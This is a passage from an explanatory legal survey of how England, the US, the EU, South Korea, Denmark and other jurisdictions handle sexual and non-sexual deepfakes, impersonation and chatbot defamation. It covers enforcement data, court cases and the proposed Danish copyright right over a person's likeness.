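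Prosecutions for minor offences must normally start within six months, which would have blocked many cases because victims often learn of a fake long after it was made. The Act allows a prosecution to start up to three years after the offence, as long as it starts within six months of the prosecutor having enough evidence.

### Should making a private fake be a crime?

The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, advised in 2022 against an offence of merely making an intimate deepfake. It considered making one less harmful than sharing one, and expected the offence to be hard to enforce. The intuition is that nobody goes to prison for a sexual fantasy or a private sketch, and that a woman who never learns of a picture seems unharmed by it.

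Supporters of the offence dispute the comparison with fantasy because a realistic file, unlike a thought, can leak or be sent to the woman's employer in seconds. If she learns that a colleague made one, she has to work beside him knowing it exists, even if he promises that nobody else has seen it. Supporters also see making the file as a violation, because he has used her body sexually without her consent. Not everyone will accept that argument, but the risk of leaks and the harm of discovery do not depend on it.

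The difficulty of enforcement is a better objection, since police cannot know about a picture that only its maker has seen. They are most likely to find it after seizing a phone for another reason. In the Ohio case that Beck describes, a woman reported threatening messages, and police who examined the suspect's phone found two more women he had targeted. A creation offence then lets prosecutors charge the suspect for each fake without proving who sent it, but it will seldom start an investigation by itself.

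Once private creation becomes a priority offence, Ofcom will also be able to hold platforms to account for the risk of it. This wider authority may matter more than the number of people the police catch.

Critics also worry about giving teenagers criminal records, but limiting the new English creation offence would not change how police and prosecutors treat most pupils. The offence covers only pictures that appear to show adults, so a 15-year-old who fakes a nude of a classmate usually comes under the older and harsher law on indecent images of children. Police and prosecutors can choose a caution or leave the matter to the school.

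The US constitution is a further obstacle. Cole reports that in August 2026 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers possessing AI-made child abuse images at home if they show no real child. The ruling does not settle the law on fakes of real people, who have privacy and reputations to protect. Still, defendants under laws like those in Texas and Florida could argue that the government may not punish them for what they make and keep at home.

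### The European Union's minimum rules

The EU's 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise sharing sexual deepfakes without consent, and threatening to share them, by 14 June 2027. It does not require them to criminalise making a deepfake and keeping it, but they can do so because the directive sets only a minimum.

The directive's deepfake offence applies when someone produces or alters the material and then makes it accessible to the public. The material must appear to show the person in sexually explicit activities, and the conduct must be likely to cause serious harm. A fake that shows a woman standing naked may not meet the first condition, so a country could copy the directive's words without covering it. Defendants can also dispute whether serious harm was likely, which the basic English offence does not require. However, the directive's preamble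 treats material as accessible to the public if it could reach a number of people, so a group chat may qualify. The offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least one year in prison.

The Netherlands already punishes making and keeping sexual deepfakes, which the directive does not require. In countries with no law on deepfakes, the directive will at least give police an offence they can use once a picture starts to spread.

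### Convictions and arrests

Only one person had been convicted under the Take It Down Act's deepfake offence by July 2026, according to Beck. That person, James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, harassed at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025. He had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. He made pornographic videos of one woman with her father, sent them to her co-workers, and threatened to circulate fakes of women unless their mothers sent him nude photographs. In September a judge sentenced him to 15 years.

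His 15-year sentence gives little indication of how courts will treat an ordinary case. The deepfake count carried a maximum of two years, so at least 13 of the 15 years must come from his other crimes, which included cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child abuse. The Act had also been law for only the last few weeks of his campaign.

On 20 May 2026 federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against two more men, who are presumed innocent. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*, prosecutors allege that one published at least 360 albums showing about 90 women and the other about 113 albums showing about 50, some of them private individuals. Beck thinks the Act is useful against prolific offenders but doubts that it will prevent isolated abuse. Three cases are too few to judge the Act, but all three involved many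 victims.

South Korean police have acted on a much larger scale. Between November 2024 and October 2025 they booked 3,557 suspects for online sexual crimes of every kind, including child abuse material and secret filming, The Korea Herald reports. They took only 221 into custody, so it is misleading to call the total "arrests". Deepfakes accounted for 1,553 reported cases, and 895 of the suspects in those cases, or 61.8%, were teenagers. The often-cited figure of 47.6% is the share of teenagers among all 3,557 suspects.

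Police identified 1,506 suspects in the next crackdown, from 17 November 2025 to June 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Teenager Referred to Prosecutors for Producing and Distributing Deepfake Sexual Crime Content* (2026). That is about 200 a month, down from nearly 300 in the previous year. The fall could mean fewer crimes, fewer reports or less police work, and the total does not separate deepfakes from other offences. The newspaper gives an example typical of what police describe, in which a high school student is accused of making and distributing fakes of three classmates. Police sent the case to prosecutors, and a school committee reportedly ordered the student to change schools.

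England's creation offence is too new to have a useful enforcement record. It does not apply to fakes made before 6 February 2026, and prosecutors may bring charges years after the event. The charity Refuge obtained older data on intimate image offences in general from 24 police forces. They recorded 13,860 offences between January 2019 and July 2022, and about 4% led to a charge. Most of those cases would have involved real images, where the victim often knows who had the picture. Police have fewer leads on an anonymous deepfake, because anyone with access to the victim's social media could have made it.

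### Why police cannot do a regulator's job

Police have to identify a suspect before they can bring a criminal case. The FBI identified one of the men charged in New York by linking his driving records to his profile picture on the website, Beck reports, but careful offenders don't post photos of themselves. South Korea has put specialist teams in its regional police forces and, since June 2025, has allowed officers to work undercover in cases with adult victims. Few police forces give these crimes that much attention. A platform regulator can require a service to deal with a fake even if nobody knows who made it.

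Criminal law also tends not to cover platforms. The English sharing offence expressly excludes the provider of an internet service through which someone else shares a picture. Laws on supplying nudification tools are an exception, but they apply to the sellers, not the services on which the fakes circulate.

A conviction does not by itself remove the image. Under the Take It Down Act, a court must order an offender to forfeit the material they distributed and the equipment they used, and to pay restitution to the victim. English courts can take the devices and files of people they convict of creating a fake. *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (Kingsley Napley, 2026) explains that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 adds deletion orders, which can require an offender to destroy an image and take it down from the internet. All of these orders come at the end of a case, and none binds a stranger in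 another country who saved a copy.

Authorities can act sooner by seizing a website. In June 2026 the US government seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, and in September the Manhattan district attorney seized 12 sites with sexual images of about 1,200 people, according to *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (Cole, 2026). This works against sites that exist to publish fakes, but seizing an entire messaging app because of one group chat would be disproportionate.

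South Korea has strong criminal laws, but its police still depend on other bodies for removal. Financial News (2025) reports that during the 2024–25 crackdown police asked the communications regulator to delete or block 36,135 videos, and a separate support centre helped 28,356 victims. Both figures are many times the number of suspects. A victim who had to wait for police to find the maker would usually wait much longer than one who could go directly to a body with the power to remove the picture.

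### The colleague's picture before the police

In England, a man who makes a sexual deepfake of a colleague from her staff photograph commits a crime if he makes it on or after 6 February 2026, even if he only keeps it for himself. Keeping one that he made earlier or found online is not an offence there. South Korea and the Netherlands criminalise both making and keeping such an image, while Texas, Florida and the three Australian states in the table criminalise making it. Neither making nor keeping it is a specific offence under Australian or US federal law, or in Canada, Ireland or, for now, Northern Ireland. Wherever he lives, police are unlikely to find out unless he tells someone, loses his phone or becomes a suspect in another case.

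If he sends the picture to a closed group chat, most of these countries can prosecute him. Under English law, giving or showing it to even one other person counts as sharing. Australia's federal offence covers sending it over the internet, and Canada's covers distributing it without consent. In Ireland, the heavier charge depends on whether he meant to cause harm or was reckless about causing it. In the United States, it is unclear whether posting to a small group counts as publishing, which would help his defence.

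One of the friends can now act as a witness and give police the picture and the sender's name. South Korea's ban on viewing and possessing sexual deepfakes complicates this. The ban discourages people from joining groups that share them, but a member who has saved a fake may incriminate himself by reporting it. Legislators who want to punish viewing and possession should therefore protect members who report promptly, since no one else may be able to tell the woman that the picture exists.

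## Fakes that are not sexual: harassment, impersonation and false accusations

Most of the deepfake laws described so far cover only nude or sexual content. They include the Take It Down Act, the English creation offence, the EU directive's rule on deepfakes and the 48-hour removal duties. None of these covers a fake recording of a nurse insulting a patient, even if she loses her job because of it.

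The nurse would have to rely on general laws about harassment, false messages, impersonation and defamation, most of which are older than generative AI. These laws tend to require repetition, an intent to harm or a financial motive, but a fake can seriously harm someone even when none of these is present.

France took a broader approach. Article 226-8 of its criminal code punishes anyone who publishes AI-generated images or speech of a person without their consent, unless the content is obviously artificial or labelled as such. The motive does not matter, and the maximum sentence for publishing the fake online is two years in prison. In 2024 the upper house of Germany's parliament proposed a similar offence for fake recordings of a person's appearance, behaviour or words. *Governing Harms from Deepfakes in Crisis Situations* (Tsetsura, Murtuza and colleagues, 2025) lists both among the deepfake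 measures of the G7 countries.

### The Pikesville recording

On 17 January 2024, an audio clip began to spread that seemed to capture Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School near Baltimore, making racist and antisemitic remarks in private. An Instagram page about local crime with 261,000 followers shared it. Eiswert, who had worked in the county's schools for 27 years, told detectives the same day that the recording was fake and that he suspected Dazhon Darien, the school's athletic director.

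*'Life will never be the same'* (Segelbaum and Griffin, 2025) reports the account that prosecutors read in court. Eiswert had discussed not renewing Darien's contract. Darien bought a subscription to a voice-cloning website and uploaded a recording of a private conversation with Eiswert in the principal's office in 2023. Police linked him to the email account that sent the resulting clip to two teachers, and the clip was on social media about half an hour after the email. A forensic analyst found traces of AI and concluded that someone had added background noise to make the clip more convincing.

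The school system removed Eiswert as principal immediately. Angry callers swamped the front desk, staff felt unsafe, and teachers feared that Darien had hidden recording devices in the building. Eiswert received threats, including a message saying the world would be better off if he were dead. He now runs a middle school in the same county.

Police arrested Darien in April 2024, more than three months after the clip appeared. They charged him with theft, stalking, retaliating against a witness and disturbing school operations. The Banner reports that Maryland had no law on AI impersonation, so none of the charges was for faking a person's voice. The theft charge concerned payments to a coach who was Darien's roommate. The retaliation charge depended on Eiswert having started an inquiry into those payments, and the school charge depended on the two men working at a school. If an accountant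 had faked his manager's voice in the same way, only the stalking charge could have applied, and a single recording is weak evidence of stalking.

In April 2025 Darien entered an Alford plea to disturbing school operations, accepting that prosecutors could prove the case without admitting guilt. Prosecutors dropped the other charges and asked for six months, according to KVIA, and the judge gave him four. In November 2026 a federal court sentenced Darien in a case unrelated to the recording, for sexually exploiting a child, a crime that carries at least 15 years (Segelbaum 2026, *Ex-Pikesville athletic director at center of AI case sentenced*).

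Eiswert also sued Darien and the school system, accusing the system of vetting Darien badly and refusing to correct the record. The parties settled on terms that The Banner could not obtain.

Maryland's legislators acted on intimate images first, with a 2025 law that let victims sue whoever distributed them, according to UMBC's *Maryland General Assembly*, a university summary of the state's deepfake bills. A bill on other fakes stalled that year and passed in 2026. The Maryland General Assembly's *Criminal Law* (2026), in force since 1 October, makes it a felony to use AI or a deepfake, knowingly and with fraudulent intent, to cause harm by impersonating or falsely depicting someone. Harm means physical injury, serious emotional distress or economic damages. The maximum sentence is five years for one victim and ten for more than one. Victims can also sue and seek an injunction.

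Eiswert's experience would probably meet that definition of harm. "Fraudulent intent" is less certain, since it usually describes cheating someone out of something. Prosecutors could answer that the phrase means an intent to deceive, because the Act lists obtaining a benefit as a separate purpose. The definition of a deepfake also has a drafting flaw, because it includes audio recordings but its test is whether an ordinary person would think "an image" showed a real human being. The offence would still cover the Pikesville clip, because it extends to harm done with AI of any kind.

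### Harassment and the single post

English law defines harassment as a course of conduct, which means at least two occasions if there is one victim. The US federal cyberstalking offence requires a pattern of two or more acts. Canada's criminal harassment offence usually requires repeated contact, and the victim must reasonably fear for their safety. These conditions keep the police out of one-off quarrels, but they fit deepfakes badly, because someone can post a fake once and strangers can repost it 10,000 times. Those reposts do not normally count as the original poster's conduct.

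AI-written abuse fits better, because someone who uses a chatbot to write 50 insulting messages has plainly acted more than once, and it makes no difference that software chose the words. Proof is difficult, though, if the messages come from 50 accounts in 50 different styles, because the police must first show that one person sent them.

A fake profile can also amount to stalking in England. The Protection from Harassment Act 1997 lists publishing material "purporting to originate from a person" as an example of conduct associated with stalking. The prosecution must still prove a course of conduct and that the defendant knew, or should have known, that it amounted to harassment.

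Some offences require only one message. In Australia, using a phone or internet service in a way that reasonable people would regard as menacing, harassing or offensive is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison. England has an older offence of sending "grossly offensive" material over a public network. These are the most likely charges for a humiliating fake, such as a video of a man apparently wetting himself at work. But English courts apply the "grossly offensive" test strictly, so a cruel video may not qualify. South Australia's new law on artificial images explicitly covers humiliating and degrading depictions as well as sexual ones.

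### The British offence of sending a false message

The Online Safety Act 2023 created an offence that looks at first as if it were written for deepfakes. Since January 2024 a person in England and Wales has committed a crime, with a maximum of six months in prison, if he

1. sends a message containing information that he knows to be false,
2. intends it to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" to someone likely to see it, and
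3. has no reasonable excuse.

The offence does not require repetition, and the victim can be the person likely to see the message. Most of the difficulty comes from the second condition, intent to cause psychological or physical harm. A pupil who fakes a teacher's voice to make classmates laugh may not intend psychological harm to anyone. A rival who wants to get a woman sacked intends to damage her career, which is neither psychological nor physical harm, although a court might infer that he also meant to distress her.

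In October 2025 a deepfake appeared to show George Freeman, a Conservative member of parliament, defecting to Reform UK. Norfolk police first recorded it as a possible false-communications offence, then told him that it was not a crime, according to *Norfolk Tory MP told fake video is not a crime* (White, 2025). This may be because the offence is narrow and requires intent to cause psychological or physical harm. That intent is hard to show for a video that may have misled voters and embarrassed Freeman.

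### Pretending to be someone else

Freeman later wrote that the police and prosecutors would like to prosecute identity theft but had told him "there's a gap in the law". England has no general offence of impersonating a private person. Its fraud law requires an intention to gain money or property or to cause someone to lose it, so it covers a scam that uses a cloned voice but not a clone made to cause a family row.

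Canadian law is wider, since identity fraud there includes impersonating someone in order to cause them "disadvantage", and it carries a maximum sentence of ten years. It is also a crime in Canada to send information you know to be false with intent to injure or alarm, or to publish a libel you know to be false. Australia's federal identity offences apply only when the impersonation serves another serious crime, though harassing someone online may qualify.

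Several US states have impersonation offences that do not require a financial motive. California punishes credible online impersonation meant to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone, and Texas has a similar felony. In *People v Golb* (2014), New York's highest court upheld convictions of a man who had sent emails in the names of scholars he disliked, including one in which a professor seemed to admit plagiarism. The court held that injury can include damage to reputation, but it threw out charges that rested only on opening accounts in the scholars' names.

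The table sets out the best available law for each kind of fake and the public bodies that might take a complaint.

| Kind of fake | Most promising law | Main obstacle | Where a victim could complain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented speech | False-message offences in England and Canada | Proving that the maker meant harm | Police; privacy regulator in the EU and UK if the fake is public |
| Humiliating scene | Offensive-message offences in England and Australia | Embarrassment may not be enough | As above |
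| Fake profile | Impersonation offences in Canada and some US states | The maker may not mean to harm the person he copies | As above |
| Cloned voice | Fraud, if he seeks money; otherwise as for a fake profile | Live calls may leave no recording | As above; in the US, the FTC collects reports of scams |
| AI-written abuse | Harassment and stalking | Tracing many accounts to one person | Police |
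| Chatbot's false accusation | Defamation; the accuracy rule in EU and UK privacy law | Nobody meant to say it | Privacy regulator in the EU and UK |

Several countries also have a body that can order platforms to remove cyberbullying, but Ofcom cannot do this for an individual. It must make platforms deal with priority offences, which include harassment and stalking but not the false-message offence. An interviewee in PoliticsHome explains Ofcom's inaction on political deepfakes by saying that the regulator works on the priorities legislation gives it.

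The victim can also sue the maker for defamation if she knows who he is, but in England she would have to show serious harm to her reputation.

### When a chatbot invents the accusation

When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who lives in Trondheim, asked ChatGPT who he was, it said he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to kill a third and was serving a 21-year sentence (Fortune, 2025). None of this had happened. Chatbots generate plausible-sounding text and sometimes state made-up claims as fact, which researchers call hallucination.

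No criminal offence fits this, because the software had no intentions and nobody at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, knew what it had written. The GDPR, the EU privacy law that also applies in Norway, requires organisations to keep personal data accurate, and a breach doesn't require intent. In March 2025 the Vienna-based campaign group noyb complained to Norway's privacy regulator on Holmen's behalf, asking it to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model to stop it producing inaccurate results (noyb, *AI hallucinations*, 2025).

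noyb released a screenshot of the answer but not the whole conversation, in which Holmen had earlier asked about his brother. It says the claim could be reproduced on other accounts but has not shared proof. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* describes failed attempts to get the same story from five chatbots. Holmen's earlier questions may have influenced the answer, but the answer would still be false.

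The complaint was still pending 20 months after filing, according to noyb's case page. noyb (2025) had tried to keep the case out of Ireland, arguing that OpenAI's Dublin office was probably a formality and that the Irish regulator was slow to act. But the Irish regulator was in charge by June 2025.

Other people have sued, and the main suits are below, with results up to late 2026. Most details come from 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese survey of foreign cases. Details of the Canadian cases come from Powless's *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (2026).

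| Claimant and company | Place | False statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Walters, radio host, v OpenAI | Georgia, US | He had embezzled from a gun-rights group | OpenAI won, May 2025 |
| Robby Starbuck, activist, v Meta | Delaware, US | He took part in the attack on the US Capitol | Settled, August 2025; Starbuck became an adviser to Meta |
| Robby Starbuck v Google | Delaware, US | He had committed sexual assault | Judge let the case continue, July 2026 |
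| Wolf River Electric, solar firm, v Google | Minnesota, US | The state attorney general was suing it | Returned to state court, January 2026; no known ruling on the merits |
| Ashley MacIsaac, fiddler, v Google | Ontario, Canada | He was a convicted sex offender | MacIsaac ended the suit, July 2026 |
| Two publishers v Google | Munich, Germany | They were linked to scams | Court granted an injunction, May 2026; Google planned to appeal |

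Walters lost on three separate grounds. ChatGPT had made the claim to one journalist, who knew that it invented things, had seen repeated warnings and realised within 90 minutes that the story was false. The court held that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken it as fact. Walters also failed to prove that OpenAI was at fault, or that he had suffered any loss that entitled him to damages. Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, expects that a similar lawsuit would struggle in England, because a statement to one disbelieving reader does little harm. She adds that the court's reasoning will become harder to defend as people come to trust chatbots.

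MacIsaac's experience was different because people believed the AI. CKOM reports that a First Nation community confronted him with Google's AI summary, cancelled his concert and later apologised. He sued for C$1.5 million but then dropped the suit, so the Canadian courts have not decided whether a cancelled concert would change the outcome.

The Delaware judge who let Starbuck's second case proceed ruled only that it should not end at the first stage. She even declined to throw out his theory that Google deliberately built bias against him into the model. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that he learned this from the chatbot itself.

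German courts have gone furthest in holding the company responsible. Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that German law normally holds a search engine liable for other people's pages only after someone notifies it of an obvious wrong. A Munich court, however, treated Google's AI summary as Google's own statement, because the system combines sources into claims that appear in none of them. It also rejected the argument that users should check the answer themselves. In 2025, a Hamburg court had already applied personality rights to a claim that a chatbot made up, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice will consider related questions in an appeal from Hamm.

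Part of the difference from Georgia comes from what the claimants wanted. Walters wanted money, whereas a German court can order a company to stop repeating a falsehood without finding it at fault. An order to stop is also closer to what Holmen needs, but the Munich publishers had to hire lawyers to get one. Holmen could complain to a regulator himself for free, but his complaint is still pending.

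### Satire, politics and the courts

A law against all realistic fakes would also cover much comedy. Impressionists have long put invented words in politicians' mouths, and AI lets anyone do it. WCBM's *AI deepfake of Kamala Harris sparks controversy in Carroll County race* (2026) describes an AI video, posted by a supporter of one candidate in a Maryland Republican primary, in which the former vice-president seemed to endorse his opponent. Some viewers would see a joke about the opponent's politics and others a lie to voters, and a prosecutor would have to decide which it was.

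American courts have been hostile to laws that make such choices during elections. In *United States v Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court held that a statement does not lose First Amendment protection just because it is false. California passed a law in 2024 against materially deceptive election content. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with a clone of Kamala Harris's voice, sued. A federal judge blocked most of the law within weeks and struck it down in August 2025. He also struck down a companion law that required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes, because it conflicted with Section 230.

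A British case supports a more practical worry about how police use broad offences. In 2010 a court convicted Paul Chambers under the law on offensive and menacing messages after he joked on Twitter about blowing up an airport that had closed for snow. The High Court quashed the conviction two years later, but he had already lost his job.

Barrington (2025), in *Generative AI is Neither Too Unprecedented Nor Too New to Regulate*, argues that companies use free speech to steer the debate away from harm, and that regulators should consider consent and intent. Consent works well as a test when a private person's face appears in a degrading video, but badly for politicians, who would rarely agree to a satire of themselves. Intent is a more useful test, and Maryland's legislators relied on it. Katie Fry Hester, the bill's sponsor, told The Banner that they added the words "to cause harm" to avoid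 infringing the First Amendment. The French exception for labelled or obvious fakes also lets satirists stay within the law, although a compulsory label can spoil a joke and an American court might treat it as compelled speech.

The best reply is that the California cases were about elections, and the Supreme Court protects speech on public issues more strongly than speech on purely private matters. A law limited to realistic fakes of private people, published without a label and with intent to cause serious harm, would cover the Eiswert case but not the Harris videos. It is debatable whether a school principal counts as a private person, though, and no appeal court has ruled on Maryland's new law.

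### The teacher and the woman with the cloned voice

The teacher in the fake racist video could reasonably ask the police to act in most of these countries, but much depends on what the pupil intended and knew. In England the false-message offence applies if he meant to cause the teacher psychological harm, but probably not if a joke got out of hand. One post is not harassment there. In Canada prosecutors would need to prove that he intended to injure or alarm, or that he published a libel he knew to be false. Australia's offence may be easier to prove because it depends on how reasonable people would regard the post. In Maryland the pupil could face the same charge as Darien, since the video would disrupt a school, and also the new felony if prosecutors could prove fraudulent intent.

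Police may well prefer to let the school deal with a child. The teacher's more urgent problem is likely to be the employer, which can suspend staff in an afternoon, whereas investigators needed months to build the case against Darien. Suing a pupil with no money for defamation would achieve little. Eiswert could sue his employer only because he could allege that the school system had itself done something wrong.

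A stranger who uses a woman's face and voice on a fake profile is harder to prosecute, because he may not want to harm her. Perhaps he liked her photographs and wanted to talk to people as someone attractive. Canada's identity-fraud offence requires an intent to gain an advantage or cause a disadvantage, and it is arguable whether company and attention count as an advantage. California's offence applies only if his purpose is to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone, and Maryland's requires both harm and fraudulent intent. English fraud law does not apply because he wants no money. English stalking law might apply if he keeps the profile going after she has asked him to stop, because he would then know how it affects her.

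Outside the criminal law, a victim of impersonation can report the fake profile to the platform and, in the EU or the UK, complain to the privacy regulator. If the impersonator published her cloned voice without labelling it as AI-generated, French prosecutors would not have to prove a motive, but they would still have to identify him.

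## Private legal claims over a person's face and voice

If no regulator has authority over the person who made a fake and the police see no crime, the victim can still sue, but she needs a defendant she can name and a legal claim that covers what he did. Some laws treat a face and voice as something a person can sell, and others as part of the person. The difference matters most to someone like the woman in the fourth invented case, because neither she nor the stranger who put her face and cloned voice on a fake profile is selling anything.

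### Claims based on commercial value

In the United States, the right of publicity lets people control the use of their identity. It comes from state law. In California, the version that judges developed has four elements:

1. the defendant used the claimant's identity;
2. he did so to his own advantage, commercial or otherwise;
3. she did not consent;
4. she suffered injury as a result.

California also has a statute that covers knowing use of someone's name, voice or likeness on products or in advertising. New York's statute requires use for advertising or trade. Neither statute covers a fake profile that advertises nothing.

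The judge-made claim looks better for the woman, because the stranger gains company and attention from her face. Her voice is harder to protect. In *Midler v Ford* (1988), an appeals court allowed Bette Midler's claim over a car advertisement in which another singer imitated her, and a jury later awarded her $400,000. It did so because Midler was a professional singer with a distinctive, widely known voice and Ford had copied it to sell a product. By contrast, only the woman's friends and colleagues would know her voice, and the stranger is selling nothing.

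Courts often measure the loss by the fee the claimant could have charged and the profit the defendant made. An actor can prove a fee with old contracts. A woman whose face a stranger uses in an online profile could have charged almost nothing, and the stranger makes almost no profit, even if she loses friends because of it. California's statute sets minimum damages of $750 for people who can prove distress but no commercial loss, which would not pay for much of a lawyer's time. In *Fraley v Facebook* (2011), a judge accepted that ordinary users' endorsements had commercial value when Facebook used them in advertisements shown to the users' friends. Each claimant received about $15 in the later settlement.

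Canada's tort of appropriation of personality, a civil wrong for which the victim can sue, has the same bias. The claimant must show that someone used her identity without permission for gain, usually in a way that suggests she endorses something. The Ontario Court of Appeal recognised the claim in *Krouse v Chrysler Canada* (1973), but the football player who sued lost because the picture did not suggest that he endorsed the cars. English law gives people no general right in their own image. Rihanna was able to sue a shop that sold T-shirts with her picture on them, but only because customers might think she had approved the shirts.

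### Claims based on privacy and dignity

Australians have been able to sue over serious invasions of privacy since 10 June 2025. The claimant must show that:

- the defendant intruded on her seclusion or misused information about her;
- a person in her position would reasonably have expected privacy;
- he acted intentionally or recklessly;
- the invasion was serious;
- the public interest in her privacy outweighs any competing public interest.

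She does not have to prove financial loss, and the information can be false, so a deepfake can qualify. The court can award money for distress, with a cap of at least A$478,550, and order the defendant to destroy the material or apologise. The woman with the fake profile might still struggle to show that she had an expectation of privacy if the stranger took her photographs from a public account, though a sexual deepfake is an easier case. The tort does not apply to defendants under 18, so the teacher in the third case could not sue the pupil under it.

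Many US states, though not Texas or Florida, recognise a claim for "false light", or publicity that gives a false and highly offensive impression of someone. The defendant must have known that the impression was false or been reckless about whether it was. An Ontario court adopted a similar claim in 2019. The claim suits the fake racist video better than the fake profile, which may be flattering.

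A 2022 federal law, from which the Take It Down Act takes its definition of intimate images, lets victims sue whoever disclosed such an image. They can claim fixed damages of $150,000 instead of proving their losses. Whether the law covers AI fakes is disputed. In January 2026 the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, a bill meant to settle the question.

Quebec's law protects private people more than the law in the rest of Canada does. Under its Civil Code, using someone's name, image, likeness or voice invades their privacy unless the purpose is to legitimately inform the public. Germany has required consent to circulate a person's picture since 1907, with exceptions for matters such as current events. German courts protect voices through a broader right of personality. The Netherlands has a portrait right. Dirk Visser, a law professor quoted in Leiden University's *Danish citizens to get copyright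 to their whole body* (2025), describes it as one of several existing ways to challenge deepfakes.

China used to ban unauthorised use of a person's likeness only if it was for profit. Its Civil Code, in force since 2021, dropped that condition, explicitly bans forging a likeness with information technology, and extends similar protection to voices. It also covers making an image, so it could apply to a man who makes a sexual deepfake of his colleague and keeps it on his phone.

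| Claim | Must the use be commercial? | Could the woman with the fake profile sue the stranger? |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York publicity statutes | Yes | No |
| California's judge-made right of publicity | No, but he must gain some advantage | Perhaps, for little money |
| Canadian appropriation of personality | Usually | Probably not |
| Australian privacy tort | No | Yes, if she could expect privacy and the invasion was serious |
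| Quebec, German and Chinese image rights | No | Yes |

Even in the countries with broader rights, professionals may recover more money than other people. In 2025 a Berlin court awarded a well-known voice actor €4,000 over two online videos that used an AI imitation of his voice. The court based the amount on what a licence would have cost.

### Denmark's plan for everyone's face and voice

In June 2025, nine parties in Denmark's parliament agreed on a plan to give everyone a right against realistic digital imitations of themselves, and the government then sent the European Commission a *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*. Its Section 73a would prohibit making available to the public a realistic digital imitation of someone's physical characteristics, such as their appearance or voice, without their consent. The person imitated would hold the right, whether famous or not and whatever their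 nationality, and it would last until 50 years after the year of their death. Performers would get a similar right over imitations of their performances.

An imitation counts as realistic if people could confuse it with the real person. The notes to the draft suggest that an imitation with discreet elf ears might still qualify, while one with neon green skin and pink eyes probably would not. The right does not depend on profit or intent, so it would apply even against someone who shared a fake carelessly.

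Caricature, satire, parody and criticism of those in power are exempt, unless the imitation is misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) describes the same exemption in the bill the government introduced in October. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, admits the line will be hard to draw and would leave the courts to decide where it falls, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). Someone had turned one of her photographs into a video in which she seemed to speak.

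The plan would help most victims mainly by making it easier to get fakes removed. People who report illegal content under the Digital Services Act have to explain why it is illegal. In *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, Karttunen (2026) explains that the Danish right would give those reports a firmer legal basis. The woman with the fake profile would only have to explain that it imitates her realistically and that she never agreed to it. She would not need the stranger's name or a lawyer. But large platforms could comply by blocking the profile only in Denmark, so people elsewhere might still see it.

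Compensation would be slower, because she would have to identify the stranger and sue him. The Star's *Denmark seeks to make it illegal to spread deepfake images* (2025) reports that he would not face a fine or prison under the new right. Denmark's existing offence of identity theft might apply, but it covers only improper uses of someone's identity, and the victim usually has to bring the prosecution herself.

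The right would not cover fakes shared in private. In 2021 an unknown Instagram account sent the Danish streamer Marie Watson one of her own holiday photographs, altered to make her appear naked. AP's *Denmark eyes new law to protect citizens from AI deepfakes* uses her experience as an example of the problem, but Section 73a would not have applied unless the sender also published the picture. It probably would not cover a picture sent to a few friends in a closed chat either.

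The plan has slipped several times. The draft set a start date of 1 July 2026, but the government did not introduce the bill until 8 October. Stampe hoped it would take effect around the turn of the year. The bill still needed parliament's approval, and no final vote had been made public by early December.

### Is copyright the wrong instrument?

Copyright normally protects things that people create, and the copyright in a photograph belongs to the photographer, not to the person pictured. The Dutch copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz argues in Wolters Kluwer's *Deepfake Bills in Denmark and the Netherlands* that intellectual property exists to create markets in which people sell permission to use things. In his view, Denmark's plan and a similar Dutch bill therefore present deepfakes as a licensing opportunity. He would rather base new rules on privacy law if the concern is privacy and reputation,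 and on media or election law if it is public trust.

The Danish draft lets people transfer the right to use an imitation by agreement. A company could therefore ask a young performer for broad permission in a contract that she has little power to negotiate. A personality right could also require consent, but legislators could more easily limit what people may sign away under it, because its main purpose would be to protect the person.

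According to Communia's *European Commission echoes concerns about Danish copyright proposal on deepfakes* (2026), the Commission asked Denmark in February to consider laws other than copyright for protecting personal characteristics. It also pointed out that labelling an AI fake might remove the risk of confusion on which the Danish right depends. A man could then post a realistic video of his former wife, label it as AI-generated, and argue that Section 73a did not apply. Communia, which campaigns for limits on copyright, would prefer a general personality right.

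Another objection concerns free speech. The Danish think tank Justitia is concerned that Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation", according to a question to the minister in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del*, a record of the parliament's culture committee. Without a clear definition, satirists would find it hard to know when they had lost their exemption.

Supporters reply that what the right does matters more than which statute contains it. The IPKat guest post *Deepfakes* accepts that the subject belongs to personality rights, but argues that putting the protection in the Copyright Act does not make it a copyright. The Danish authorities say much the same in their notes. The clause's location makes little difference to a victim who wants a profile removed. The gap for labelled fakes is more serious, and moving the clause to another statute would not close it.

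### Section 230 and the American bills

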